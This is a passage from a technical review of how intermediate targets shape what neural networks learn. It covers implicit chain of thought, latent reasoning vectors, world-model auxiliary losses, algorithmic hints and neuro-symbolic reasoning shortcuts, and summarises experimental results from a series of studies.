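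A network can add numbers without replaying the steps. Their order does not matter, so one attention layer can collect them all, and the non-linear part of the layer can find the remainder of the total. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that networks spread the steps across their width rather than across layers. One-layer networks succeed at the task, which is strong evidence that they do not replay the steps, since they have no second layer in which to continue. The comparison of network shapes is weaker evidence, because deep, narrow networks may be harder to train for unrelated reasons.

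### Worse answers on unusual inputs

The compressed procedure was often less reliable than the written one. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on numbers drawn uniformly, then tested them on sequences with larger numbers. Networks that wrote every state lost little accuracy. In two runs tracked through training, accuracy on the larger-number sequences fell as more of the trace was removed. Final networks with near-perfect accuracy on ordinary sequences could do well or badly on the larger-number ones, depending on the random seed.

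A calculation for 25 numbers from 0 to 4 suggests why. Their total averages 50 under the training distribution, with a standard deviation of about 7, and 80 under the test distribution. Totals near 80 are therefore very rare in training, which leaves a network that adds all the numbers before taking the remainder modulo 5 with almost no training on them. If the network writes each state instead, it only ever adds two numbers from 0 to 4, and all 25 combinations occur many times in training. Tsilivis and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a shallow network has to learn the remainder of a sum of many numbers instead of two.

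The network that writes out its states and the network that doesn't agree on ordinary sequences but disagree on unusual ones. Once the steps are removed, having trained on them does not make the network as reliable as the procedure they describe.

Networks also internalised addition modulo 11 or 13 less often than addition modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a transformer can represent addition more compactly when the modulus has small factors. For example, the Chinese Remainder Theorem allows a network to add modulo 15 by solving the smaller problems modulo 3 and modulo 5. They conjecture that compact solutions are easier to learn. But 16 is a power of a single prime, so this construction does not make addition modulo 16 more compact, and the conjecture does not explain why networks internalised it more often than addition modulo 13.

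### Which steps to remove first

For addition modulo 3, 5 and 7, deleting states from the start of the trace worked in about a third of runs, while deleting them from the end never worked. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this has to do with position. When states are deleted from the start, the network always does its growing calculation in the same place, just before the first written state, whereas deleting from the end moves that place at every stage.

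A schedule is not essential, however. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a random mixture of traces of all lengths, with an extra token in each question that specified the answer's length. These networks also learned to answer directly. Unlike networks trained with the schedule, they could still write the full trace on request, which improved their accuracy on unusual sequences. So the benefit does not depend on gradually forgetting the steps, and it may come from practising short and long versions of the same task with the same weights.

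### Two ways to internalise parity

In parity, the final answer gives gradient descent almost no direction until the network has found every secret bit. Two theorems from 2026 explain how showing steps in training and then removing them can avoid this problem, and the networks they describe compute parity in different ways.

Tsilivis and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose the secret bits are x₁, x₃, x₆ and x₈, and the trace gives the parity of the first one, then the first two, the first three and all four. In the first stage, the network learns to produce x₁ as its first output. Training then deletes that value from the trace, so the first output must now be the parity of x₁ and x₃. The network already uses x₁, so it has to find only one more bit. Each later stage also adds one bit, so the network never has to find several at once.

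At the end, the network adds up the four secret bits and applies a fixed curve that returns 1 for odd totals and 0 for even ones. If the bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the total is 3 and the answer is 1. This calculation doesn't use the partial parities that guided the training.

Huang and colleagues proved a result for deeper networks, using a training schedule that removes the trace faster. The trace is the tree of partial parities that Kim and Suzuki used. Each stage of training blanks out one whole level of the tree, and one more layer of the network learns to compute that level. With k secret bits, this takes log₂ k stages and log₂ k layers, so 16 bits need four stages, compared with 15 if the partial parities were removed one at a time. Each stage takes a single gradient step, and the number of examples required grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

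In an experiment with 30 input bits, 16 of them secret, the loss jumped whenever a level disappeared and then fell back almost to zero. The final network was right on all validation examples, and each layer attended to the two values it had to combine. The network replays the steps layer by layer, but Huang and colleagues built in that arrangement. They fixed in advance which layer is active at which level of the tree, and they prevented each position from reading values at its own level or above. They also kept the blanked positions in the input, where the network could use them as working space.

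Both networks compute the same function, but one computes every partial parity along the way and the other computes none. The architecture determined which procedure emerged, since the one-layer network has too few layers for a tree and already contains the curve that turns a total into a parity. The theorems show that a solution can stay accurate when its steps are removed, but they give no reason to expect an ordinary transformer to keep computing those steps.

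Intermediate steps can also help when they are supplied as inputs instead of written out. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a plain network to compute the parity of 12 secret bits in 25-bit inputs, with 10% of the answers flipped at random, and gave it the partial parities as extra inputs. They then replaced these hints with random noise, one more at each stage. The network learned to solve the task without them, while a network that never received useful hints failed.

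### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Simply removing the written steps has worked less well for word problems, which need different steps each time, than for multiplication and parity, which have fixed procedures. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, after training models on 385,000 similar problems with short written calculations.

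Two of these methods replace the written steps with hidden vectors. In Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. It does this a fixed number of times and then writes the answer. Training gradually replaces the written steps with these vectors, but the vectors have no targets. CODI works similarly but also trains the model to match hidden activations from a version that writes its steps, which gives the vectors an indirect target.

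Wei and colleagues added a direct target for each step. During training, a second language model, the decoder, has to write out the kth step of the solution from the hidden vector zₖ alone. The loss is again a weighted sum of the errors on the steps and on the answer. The error on the steps passes back through the decoder into the main model and shapes its hidden vectors. The decoder isn't needed after training, so answering takes no longer than before. The table gives the percentage of test problems each method solved with GPT-2 and three sizes of Meta's Llama models.

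| Training method | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Written steps, removed in stages | 30.1 | 19.0 | – | – |
| Coconut | 36.6 | 33.2 | – | – |
| Coconut with step labels | 44.8 | 42.2 | – | – |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| CODI with step labels | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Written steps, kept | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 | 71.7 |

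Implicit chain of thought was perfect on multiplication, but on Llama 1B it did worse than training on answers alone. Step labels improved Coconut by eight or nine points but CODI by only 0.6 to 3.4 points, perhaps because CODI already had some guidance about the steps. The smallest gain amounts to about eight of the 1,319 test problems and could easily be due to chance.

Coconut's training could also collapse. With five hidden vectors, accuracy in one failed run fell to 12.5%. Wei and colleagues found that the vectors had become nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run. The vectors still encoded numbers but had mostly lost operations such as plus and minus. Step labels discourage this because a decoder cannot produce different steps from identical vectors. With the labels, the average distance was 32.8, and accuracy remained stable with up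 to eight hidden steps.

Correct step labels can also raise or lower accuracy depending on the decoder used in training. A decoder the same size as the Llama 1B model raised CODI's accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but decoders with three billion and eight billion parameters lowered it to about 50%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders represent text differently from the main model, which makes training harder.

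In the collapsed runs, training failed. For the other comparisons, test accuracy alone does not show whether the models without step labels failed to fit the training problems or fitted them but generalised less well. The multiplication study is clearer because it also reports accuracy on the training data.

### Labels for every hidden position

At three billion parameters, even CODI with step labels remained nine points behind a model that writes its steps. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) nearly closed this gap with LOTUS, a system described in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. It gives the model six blocks of 25 blank positions, one block per step, and runs the whole network over all of them six times. After the last pass, the model's ordinary output layer has to predict the matching token of the written solution at each position. As in SIM-CoT,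 the loss adds this step error to the answer error. In use, the model writes the answer directly from the hidden vectors, without converting the blocks into text.

With Llama 3B, LOTUS solved 70.0% of the test problems, compared with 71.5% for written steps. Its reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds instead of 339. When the training solutions were full sentences, the two methods solved about the same share of problems, 68.1% and 68.4%, and LOTUS reasoned almost seven times faster.

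Without the step labels, the same design reached 63.3%, so the labels added 6.7 points. The rest of the improvement over training on answers alone came from the extra positions and passes. The labels also depended on these positions and passes, because an intermediate target is of little use if the network lacks the depth or space to compute it. Models trained with only two passes solved 14.6% of the problems, compared with 38.3% for an ordinary model trained without steps. Four passes raised accuracy to 52.6%. One position per step gave 49.7%, and five gave 67.5%.

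Fan and colleagues then checked what the hidden vectors contained by reading them through the model's output layer. The top prediction was the correct step token 70.9% of the time. Without the step labels, this fell to 9.4%. It was also only 9.1% in a model trained on the step labels without the answer loss, although those tokens were its entire target. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of the answer loss, which would have pushed the positions towards one coherent solution.

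The vectors also contained traces of solutions that were not in the labels. One problem, whose answer was 108, had two valid solutions. The numbers 24 and 18 belong only to the second solution, but they appeared among the model's predictions. Across the test, numbers unique to an alternative solution appeared among the top five predictions at some position 64% of the time. The model had evidently learned to do more than recite one solution per problem.

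The version without step labels solved 63.3% of the problems, although its vectors rarely matched the written steps, so hidden computation can be useful without being readable to people. The labels made the vectors more readable and more accurate, but a readout through the output layer is still a kind of probe and doesn't show whether the answer depends on the readable steps. Swapping in the vectors for the same step of a different problem would test this.

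## Extra targets for the state of a game, a map or an algorithm

Many tasks have a state, such as the pieces on a board or a taxi's position on a map, that designers can use as an intermediate target if they know it. Training on this target usually makes the state easier to read from the model's activations, but few experiments have directly tested whether the model's predictions then depend on it. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) did so in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, using transformers that solve a small Rubik's Cube. They trained some of the models to predict the cube's state as well as the next move, then replaced the state inside the model with that of another cube.

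### A small Rubik's Cube

The 2×2×2 cube has 24 coloured squares and about 3.67 million possible arrangements, all of them at most 11 moves from the solution. The transformers read the colours of a scrambled cube and learned to predict the shortest solution, move by move. The data did not show how the cube looked after each move, so the models had to work that out. The study combined two losses:

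- L(moves), the error in predicting the next move of the solution
- L(state), the error in predicting the colour of each square after the moves so far, summed over all 24 squares

One group of models trained on L(moves) alone. A second group trained first on L(state), using sequences of random moves, and then on L(moves). A third trained on L(moves) + L(state) throughout.

Linear probes read the colours more accurately from the models trained on L(state), as expected, because L(state) rewards exactly that. The swap was a stronger test. Gupta and colleagues edited the activations much as Beckmann and colleagues did in the taxi model, replacing the directions for the current cube's colours with those for another cube's. The two cubes were equally far from the solution but had no good next move in common, so a model that relied on the state it represented should choose a move that suited the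 second cube. The models trained on L(state) did this more often, so their predictions depended on the state.

The evidence is weaker that the other models depended less on the state. The researchers made each edit with probes fitted to the model being edited, and a less accurate probe produces a less accurate edit. A model trained only on moves might rely on the state just as much but represent it in a form that linear probes miss.

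Models trained on L(state) also solved more cubes in at most three moves more than the shortest solution, and those trained on L(state) first did best. Models trained on L(state) gained more from later reinforcement learning too, which sampled several attempts at each cube and rewarded the successful ones. Reinforcement learning helped most on cubes far from the solution. Joint training is the fairer comparison with ordinary training, because it used the same move sequences and added only the state labels. The models trained on L(state) first had also seen random moves, and random data helped the Othello and taxi models even without state labels. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress, limited to one model and one task.

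The results for chess were less encouraging. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a large set of chess models trained on random or high-quality games. Some of the training methods included board-state probes. The researchers then searched for legal move sequences that would make a model predict an illegal move. In most of the models, the board states extracted by the probes had no causal role in predicting the next move.

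### Flappy Bird with three labels

Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next observation in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. An observation consisted of 180 distances to the nearest obstacle in different directions, which a separate network compressed to eight numbers. The loss was

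L = L(prediction) + λ · Σ (Wₖ·rₜ − fₖₜ)²,

where rₜ is the hidden state at time t, fₖₜ is the true value of feature k, and Wₖ is a linear probe that trains together with the network. The sum covers all times and three features: the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation. With λ = 0, the network trains on predictions alone.

As λ, the weight on the second task, rose to 64, the prediction loss kept falling on both training and test data. With λ = 64, a network predicted about as well as one twice its size trained with λ = 0.

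The probe does not increase what the network can compute, so a network with λ = 0 could have represented the solution with lower training loss, but training had not reached it. The labels also made training more stable. Among networks with 256 hidden units, 62.5% of those trained with the labels completed 500 passes through the data without diverging, compared with 10% of those trained on predictions alone. At least part of the benefit therefore came from making a good solution easier to find.

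The hidden states also became more informative about features that had no labels. With λ = 64, but not with λ = 0, probes read these features better than they could from an untrained network. Zahorodnii then stopped giving the networks new observations and fed their own predictions back to them. The predictions of networks trained with labels drifted from the true game more slowly, but only while the bird was flying between pairs of pipes. Zahorodnii did not test whether the predictions depend on the readable features, for example by changing a network's internal representation of height or speed.

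### Hints from textbook algorithms

In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks to carry out textbook algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a graph. Because they know every intermediate state of these algorithms, they can use the states as targets, called hints. For bubble sort, which repeatedly compares two items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, a hint gives the current order and the two items to compare next. The usual benchmark, CLRS, covers 30 algorithms.

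The networks apply the same component, the processor, once per step. At every step they predict the next hint, which normally becomes part of the input to the following step. The loss is the sum of the errors on all the hints and on the final output. The networks train on inputs of up to 16 items and are tested on inputs of 64, so a good score requires a procedure that works on inputs larger than those seen in training.

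Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained a network without hints that beat a standard network trained with hints on 14 of 18 algorithms. Earlier comparisons had removed both the hints and the part of the network that feeds each prediction back into the next step, so the networks without hints did less computation. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept that part and removed only its labels.

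This count is slightly inflated, because four of the 14 wins come from one sorting model. The four sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list, so without hints they are the same task. A more advanced method, Hint-ReLIC, also trains a network to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the current step. It beat the network without hints on most of the algorithms.

For sorting, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then added a target that does not prescribe a particular algorithm. An algorithm that sorts by comparing items takes the same steps on (2, 9, 5) as on (10, 40, 30), because the smallest, largest and middle items are in the same places. The researchers trained the network to have similar hidden states on such pairs at every step. To design this target, they had to know only which differences between inputs should not matter. The network's score rose from 90.7% to 98.7%, while Hint-ReLIC scored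 between 92.7% and 95.2% on the four sorting algorithms.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also compared how networks with and without hints perform insertion sort. The network without hints settled almost all of its output in the first few steps, which suggests that it processed the items in parallel. The network with hints kept more of the algorithm's sequential order, but its predicted hints were poorly related to its final output. They suggest that a network can learn the hints as a separate task, so that it produces the algorithm's states without using them to find the answer. The mismatch between the predicted hints and the final output is only indirect evidence of this.

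More recent work has improved the results with hints. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, added a loss for recovering the current hint from the network's encoding of it, so that the encoding would keep the information the next step needs. This loss and a more powerful encoder together raised the average score on all 30 algorithms from 83.6% to 87.1%. With the original encoder, the new loss made little difference. The average reached 88.4% when they hid some of the hints and trained the network to fill them in, but that is the best result from several masking rates. Their best average on the sorting algorithms was 92.1%, still below the 98.7% of the 2023 network without hints, though the two studies trained their networks differently.

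### When the labelled state is the only memory

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, obtained much better results from hints by restricting what the network can remember. An ordinary network's hidden vectors can hold much more than the hint. In the restricted network, every node of a graph must end each step in one of a few discrete states, which the hints specify. Each attention head passes a node a message from only one neighbour. Numbers such as path lengths stay in a separate channel, where the network can compare, move and add them but cannot mix them into the states.

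Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used hints to train a network restricted to discrete states on graphs with at most 16 nodes. It scored 100% on six tasks, including on graphs with 1,600 nodes. For shortest paths at that size, the better of two ordinary networks got 84.5% of the nodes right but never got every node in a graph right. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the restriction to discrete states but kept the hints, their network did no better than the ordinary ones.

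The restriction also allows only a limited number of combinations of states and messages, so the researchers could check every one. They confirmed that the network always moves to the same next state as the original algorithm, so it will give the right answer on a graph of any size. The network must also be using the labelled states, because only those states and the numbers in the separate channel pass from one step to the next.

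Discrete states were not enough without hints. When the researchers trained such networks only on the final output of breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from a starting node, none reached a perfect validation score. The best ones used their states to record each node's distance, a sensible method that failed once the distances exceeded the number of states. The restrictions also prevent the network from performing some operations that textbook algorithms need in a single step, such as averaging over all of a node's neighbours.

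### Hidden states that predict the next hidden state

Most training data have no labels for the state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use the model's own later hidden states as targets instead. Their method, NextLat, adds a small network that takes the hidden state hₜ and the next token and predicts the next hidden state, hₜ₊₁. The loss is

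L = L(token) + λ₁ · L(hidden) + λ₂ · L(agreement).

L(token) is the usual next-token loss. L(hidden) measures the distance between the predicted and the actual hidden state. Training treats the actual state as a fixed target, which helps prevent the model from making the task trivial by giving every position the same hidden state. L(agreement) compares the token probabilities that the output layer computes from the two states, so errors count for more when they affect predictions.

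An ordinary transformer can look up any earlier token when it needs it, so hₜ does not have to summarise the past. NextLat's small network cannot look up earlier tokens, so it can predict hₜ₊₁ accurately only if hₜ and the new token contain the necessary information. The same applies to hₜ₊₂ and every later hidden state in the sequence. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both tokens and hidden states perfectly, hₜ is a belief state, meaning a summary of everything in the past that is relevant to the future. For a taxi, the current intersection and the destination would be enough.

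The theorem does not guarantee a compact summary, because a hidden state that recorded the whole route would also satisfy it. L(hidden) encourages compactness because the small network has to predict the whole next hidden state, and irrelevant details of the route give it more to predict.

Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random walks from the Manhattan taxi data. The effective dimension in the table is roughly the number of independent directions that the hidden states occupy.

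| Training target | Valid routes | Compression | Effective dimension | Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

Training a model to predict several future tokens, without hidden-state targets, produced most of the improvement. It reduced the dimension almost as much as NextLat did and made the model just as robust to detours. The ordinary model's compression score was also well above the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues had found for random walks, perhaps because it trained for six passes through the data instead of one. If so, the longer training raised this score more than NextLat did.

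NextLat had a clearer advantage on a path-finding task. Several arms lead out from the centre of a graph, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given end node. The first step is hard because the model has to find the right arm, but after that every node has only one possible successor. Models trained only to predict the next token tend to learn the easy steps and never learn to choose the arm. NextLat was the only method that solved nearly all the graphs in each of three layouts. A model that chose the right arm would also have a lower next-token loss, so the extra target again helped training find a better solution.

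NextLat's gains on ordinary language were small. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.8% to at most 59.2%, and it made next-token prediction slightly worse.

The hidden states contain enough information to predict several tokens ahead. When the small network drafted text from a single hidden state, the main model accepted an average of 2.8 to 4.9 drafted tokens at a time, depending on the kind of text. But in normal use the transformer can also attend to earlier tokens, so this result does not show that it relies on the summary in the hidden state.

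### Predicting several tokens ahead

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain why predicting several future tokens makes hidden states more compact. If two histories lead to the same token a few steps later, the extra loss makes their hidden states more similar, even when their next tokens differ.

Training a model to predict more than one state ahead can also teach it steps that do not exist. The researchers trained a simple linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. A version that predicted only the next state learned the four transitions in the data. A version that also predicted the state after that strengthened the transition from A to D, which never occurs. This happened because the second version has to predict E two steps after A, and D leads to E just as C does. The additional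 target specifies a later state but not the step before it, so it has the same weakness as a target for the final answer.

Their remedy adds two further losses on the hidden state that the model already predicts for each future token. One pulls this prediction towards the hidden state the model actually reaches after reading the tokens in between, and the other pulls it towards the future token's embedding. The first loss matters more here because the actual hidden state reflects the route taken as well as the outcome.

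On a random graph with 100 nodes, an ordinary model gave 99.5% of its probability to legal moves. Predicting four tokens ahead lowered this to 98.5%. Adding the two extra losses raised it to 99.0%, which was still below the ordinary model.

The researchers also trained models on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan. The table compares three of them.

| Training target | Probe accuracy for the current intersection | Compression | Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns |
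|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92.6% | 0.108 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 96.4% | 0.114 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens with the extra losses | 96.7% | 0.143 | 73.3% |

The taxi's position became easier for a probe to read, but the models still seldom treated two routes to the same place alike. Their compression scores stayed close to the 0.10 that Vafa and colleagues found for shortest paths, so changing the target helped much less than training on random walks. One measure of how well the models distinguished different states fell from 0.357 to 0.285. None of these measures shows whether the models use the probed position to choose their turns.

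### Programs that print their variables

State labels can also appear in the training text. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) describes an early version, in which some training moves included the piece type but the test moves never did. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues used Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and an occasional print statement reveals part of the result. To predict the printed value, a model must track the rearrangements. The researchers did not print all the variables at once, because a model could then ignore everything before the last print.

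The researchers trained three networks with 280 million parameters each on sessions of up to 64 commands, with a print after every one to eight commands. One version of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, learned the task in all five runs and stayed accurate on sessions longer than those in training. A transformer trained on the same sessions did not learn to track the variables. They also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer with 600 million parameters. Its accuracy on simple swaps fell quickly as the prints became less frequent, and it did not learn to follow full rearrangements.

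DeltaNet's advantage comes from how it updates its memory. At each token, it multiplies the memory by

A = I − β·k·kᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, and the network computes the number β and the unit vector k from the token. For two variables with values a and b, let k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the update turns (a, b) into (b, a), which is exactly a swap. With β = 1, it replaces both values with their average, so the memory no longer records which was which. The successful version allows β to reach 2. The third network was a DeltaNet with β limited to 1, and it did not learn the task reliably.

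Siems and colleagues found direct evidence that the successful network uses this mechanism. In one layer, a single head consistently set β to about 2. When they reduced the range of β in each head of that layer in turn, accuracy dropped sharply for that head and did not change for any other. The printed values therefore trained a state that the network depends on, but only because its architecture could represent the necessary updates.

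Real programs are harder because a model's input does not always show what happened. Suppose a program swaps a and b with probability one half and does not reveal whether it did. The model should give each order a probability of 0.5. If the program next prints a value that rules out the swap, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0, and the model must divide by their sum to get 1 and 0. A linear update can remove the impossible order but cannot do the division. Without the division, the remaining number would be about one millionth after 20 such rounds. Siems and colleagues show that probabilities stored in the natural way in a linear network can shrink exponentially like this, while a non-linear recurrent network can avoid the problem by rescaling them.

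### Several tasks about the same cities

Additional tasks can shape a model's internal state even if none of them has an intermediate quantity as its target. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are or the area of the triangle formed by three. The training data identified each city only by a code and never included coordinates.

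Models trained on one kind of question usually answered it accurately, but their hidden states arranged the cities differently from one model to another, sometimes even when the models differed only in random seed. Training on two or three kinds of question made the arrangements much more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling, the average similarity in the later layers reached about 0.85, even between models that shared no kind of question. In a model trained on all seven kinds, a standard projection of the hidden states looked like a world map.

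Most of the single-task models were already accurate, so the added tasks mainly narrowed the choice among solutions that fitted equally well. In one case, they also helped training find a solution. A model trained only to tell whether two line segments cross could not learn to do so, but it succeeded when Park added any one of the other tasks.

Park then tested whether the shared map would help the seven-task model learn about new places. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. After training on angle questions, the model could also use the new cities in the other kinds of question, but after training on distance questions, it could use them only for distances.

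Distance questions did harm even when combined with other questions. A probe trained on the old cities located the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included distance questions. The model had evidently stored information about the new cities outside the shared map. It could answer questions about places missing from the map, so not every answer depends on the map. Park stresses that this evidence is correlational and does not explain why distance questions have this effect.

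## Labels and interventions on chosen internal variables

An extra target can make a quantity readable inside a network without making the network's answers depend on it. A designer who wants that dependence can choose an internal variable in advance and restrict how the network uses it. For example, the designer can compute the answer from the variable with a fixed rule. This guarantees that the answer depends on the variable, but the variable may not represent the quantity it is named after.

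### Two bits with the wrong meaning

In a neuro-symbolic model, a neural network reads a few named concepts from an input such as an image, and a fixed logical rule turns those concepts into an answer. The training data normally label only the answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting problem with images of two bits. The network reads the bits, and the rule outputs their XOR. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the XOR is still correct, so the labels don't reveal the error.

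| True bits | Correct answer | Network's reading | XOR of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All four answers are right, so a loss on the answers cannot distinguish this network from one that reads the bits correctly. The table covers every combination, so more images would not help. Marconato and colleagues call such a misreading a reasoning shortcut. Training does not determine what the bits mean here, even though the designer has fixed the procedure, whereas the earlier XOR networks received the true bits and training did not determine their procedure.

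Shortcuts do no harm until someone reuses the concepts. In one of the overview's examples, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops at the right times. But if an ambulance uses the same network with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

### When answers are enough

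Write g for a combination of true concepts, α(g) for the network's reading of it, and β for the rule. A reading fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the data.

Two bits have four combinations, and a network could read each one as any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. A reading preserves XOR if it maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) each to one of those two pairs, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each to one of the other two. Of the 2⁴ = 16 readings that do this, one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

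If one small network reads each bit separately, only the correct reading and the double flip remain, and a label for one bit in one image is enough to choose between them. Without this restriction, the network can treat every combination differently, so a label for one image gives no information about the others. The designer would have to label one of the bits for every combination, and the answers would then determine the other bit.

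According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), answers alone determine the concepts an unrestricted network learns only if each answer follows from exactly one combination of concept values. For two bits c₁ and c₂, the rule 2c₁ + c₂ meets this condition because its four results are all different. Restricting the network can loosen the condition. If the same network reads each bit separately, the sum c₁ + c₂ is enough, because swapping 0 and 1 in both bits would change a sum of 0 to 2.

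The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the number of combinations that share an answer. If M combinations share an answer, they multiply the number of readings that fit by M^M. With three bits, four combinations share each of the two XOR answers, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings fit.

### The measured effect of concept labels

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to compute XOR on every combination of three bits. They collected 30 models of each kind that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and all 90 had learned shortcuts. When they made the models read each bit separately, none learned shortcuts. A network that flips every bit would fail this task, because flipping three bits changes their parity.

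The next task was adding two handwritten digits, with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training data. Each pair had two even digits or two odd ones, so the models could still learn shortcuts even though they read each digit separately. The table shows the models' F1 scores for identifying the digits, where 100 is perfect. The entropy penalty encourages a model to use all the digits about equally often.

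| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| With entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| With both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

The models trained on answers alone scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but got almost every digit wrong. Digit labels alone helped little, but two of the three methods identified most digits with both the labels and the penalty.

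A second task can sometimes replace labels. In a smaller experiment with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog scored 0 on the digits when it learned only their sums, 37.6 when it learned only their products, and 99.8 when it learned both. Similarly, in Park's work with cities, training on more kinds of questions made the models' maps more alike.

Labels had a clearer effect on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear. They raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, about what the concept reader scored when trained on labels alone, but its score for driving decisions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels were imperfect, and for many left turns they marked the concepts needed for the decision as absent. If they had been correct, and the only problem had been choosing between equally good solutions, training on them would not have required any loss of accuracy.

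Designers can also look for shortcuts without labels by training several models and comparing their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts, all models that fit the answers perfectly must agree. Disagreement is therefore a sign of shortcuts, though models that agree may share one.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns the rule as well as the concepts. One part of the network turns the input x into a list of concept scores c, and another computes the answer y from those scores alone:

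x → c → y.

Training combines a loss on the concepts with a loss on the answer. A strict bottleneck computes the answer only from the predicted concepts, whereas a network that predicts them with an extra head can compute the answer without using those predictions.

Learning the rule along with the concepts creates new shortcuts. If the correct output is 1 when two bits differ, a network could read the first bit as its opposite and learn to output 1 when its two readings are equal. Every answer would be right even though the first concept and the rule were both wrong. Marconato and colleagues report that such joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts. Even if labels make the concepts accurate, the learned rule can still be wrong, for example on combinations missing from the training data.

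A bottleneck can also fail through leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond the concept it names. XOR provides a small constructed example. Suppose the only labelled concept is "a or b", and the network produces these scores:

| a | b | Label for "a or b" | Concept score | Answer: is the score above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
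| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Every score rounds to its label, and every answer is the correct XOR. But "a or b" alone isn't enough to compute XOR, so the network has stored the missing information in the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. Changing the score for (1, 1) from 0.6 to its label, 1, changes the answer from right to wrong.

Rounding the scores before computing the answer would remove this leak, but the model could then answer at most three of the four inputs correctly. Another remedy is to add an unlabelled channel for whatever the named concepts leave out. Here that channel could hold "a and b", so the score for "a or b" would no longer need to carry anything else. Madsen and colleagues describe generative models that combine such a channel with a loss that pushes its contents away from those of the labelled concepts. A stronger concept loss also discourages leakage by pulling the scores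 0.6 and 0.9 towards the same value, but even a small remaining difference can affect the answer if the next layer gives it a large weight.

The unlabelled channel has its own risk. If it does most of the work, the named concepts may be accurate but nearly irrelevant.

### Concepts in a language model

Madsen and colleagues built a module of this kind into Steerling-8B, their language model with more than 33,000 concepts. The module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It splits the score ℓ(y) of each possible output token y into a sum:

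ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y).

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and the residual ρ(y) is everything the concepts do not explain. Because the model computes its output from this sum, removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount. Additional losses align the concepts with their labels and limit the residual.

To supply the labels, a language model first tagged 44 million passages of text, producing about 500 million tags. The researchers grouped the tags into concepts and trained an annotator, which then labelled more than a trillion tokens.

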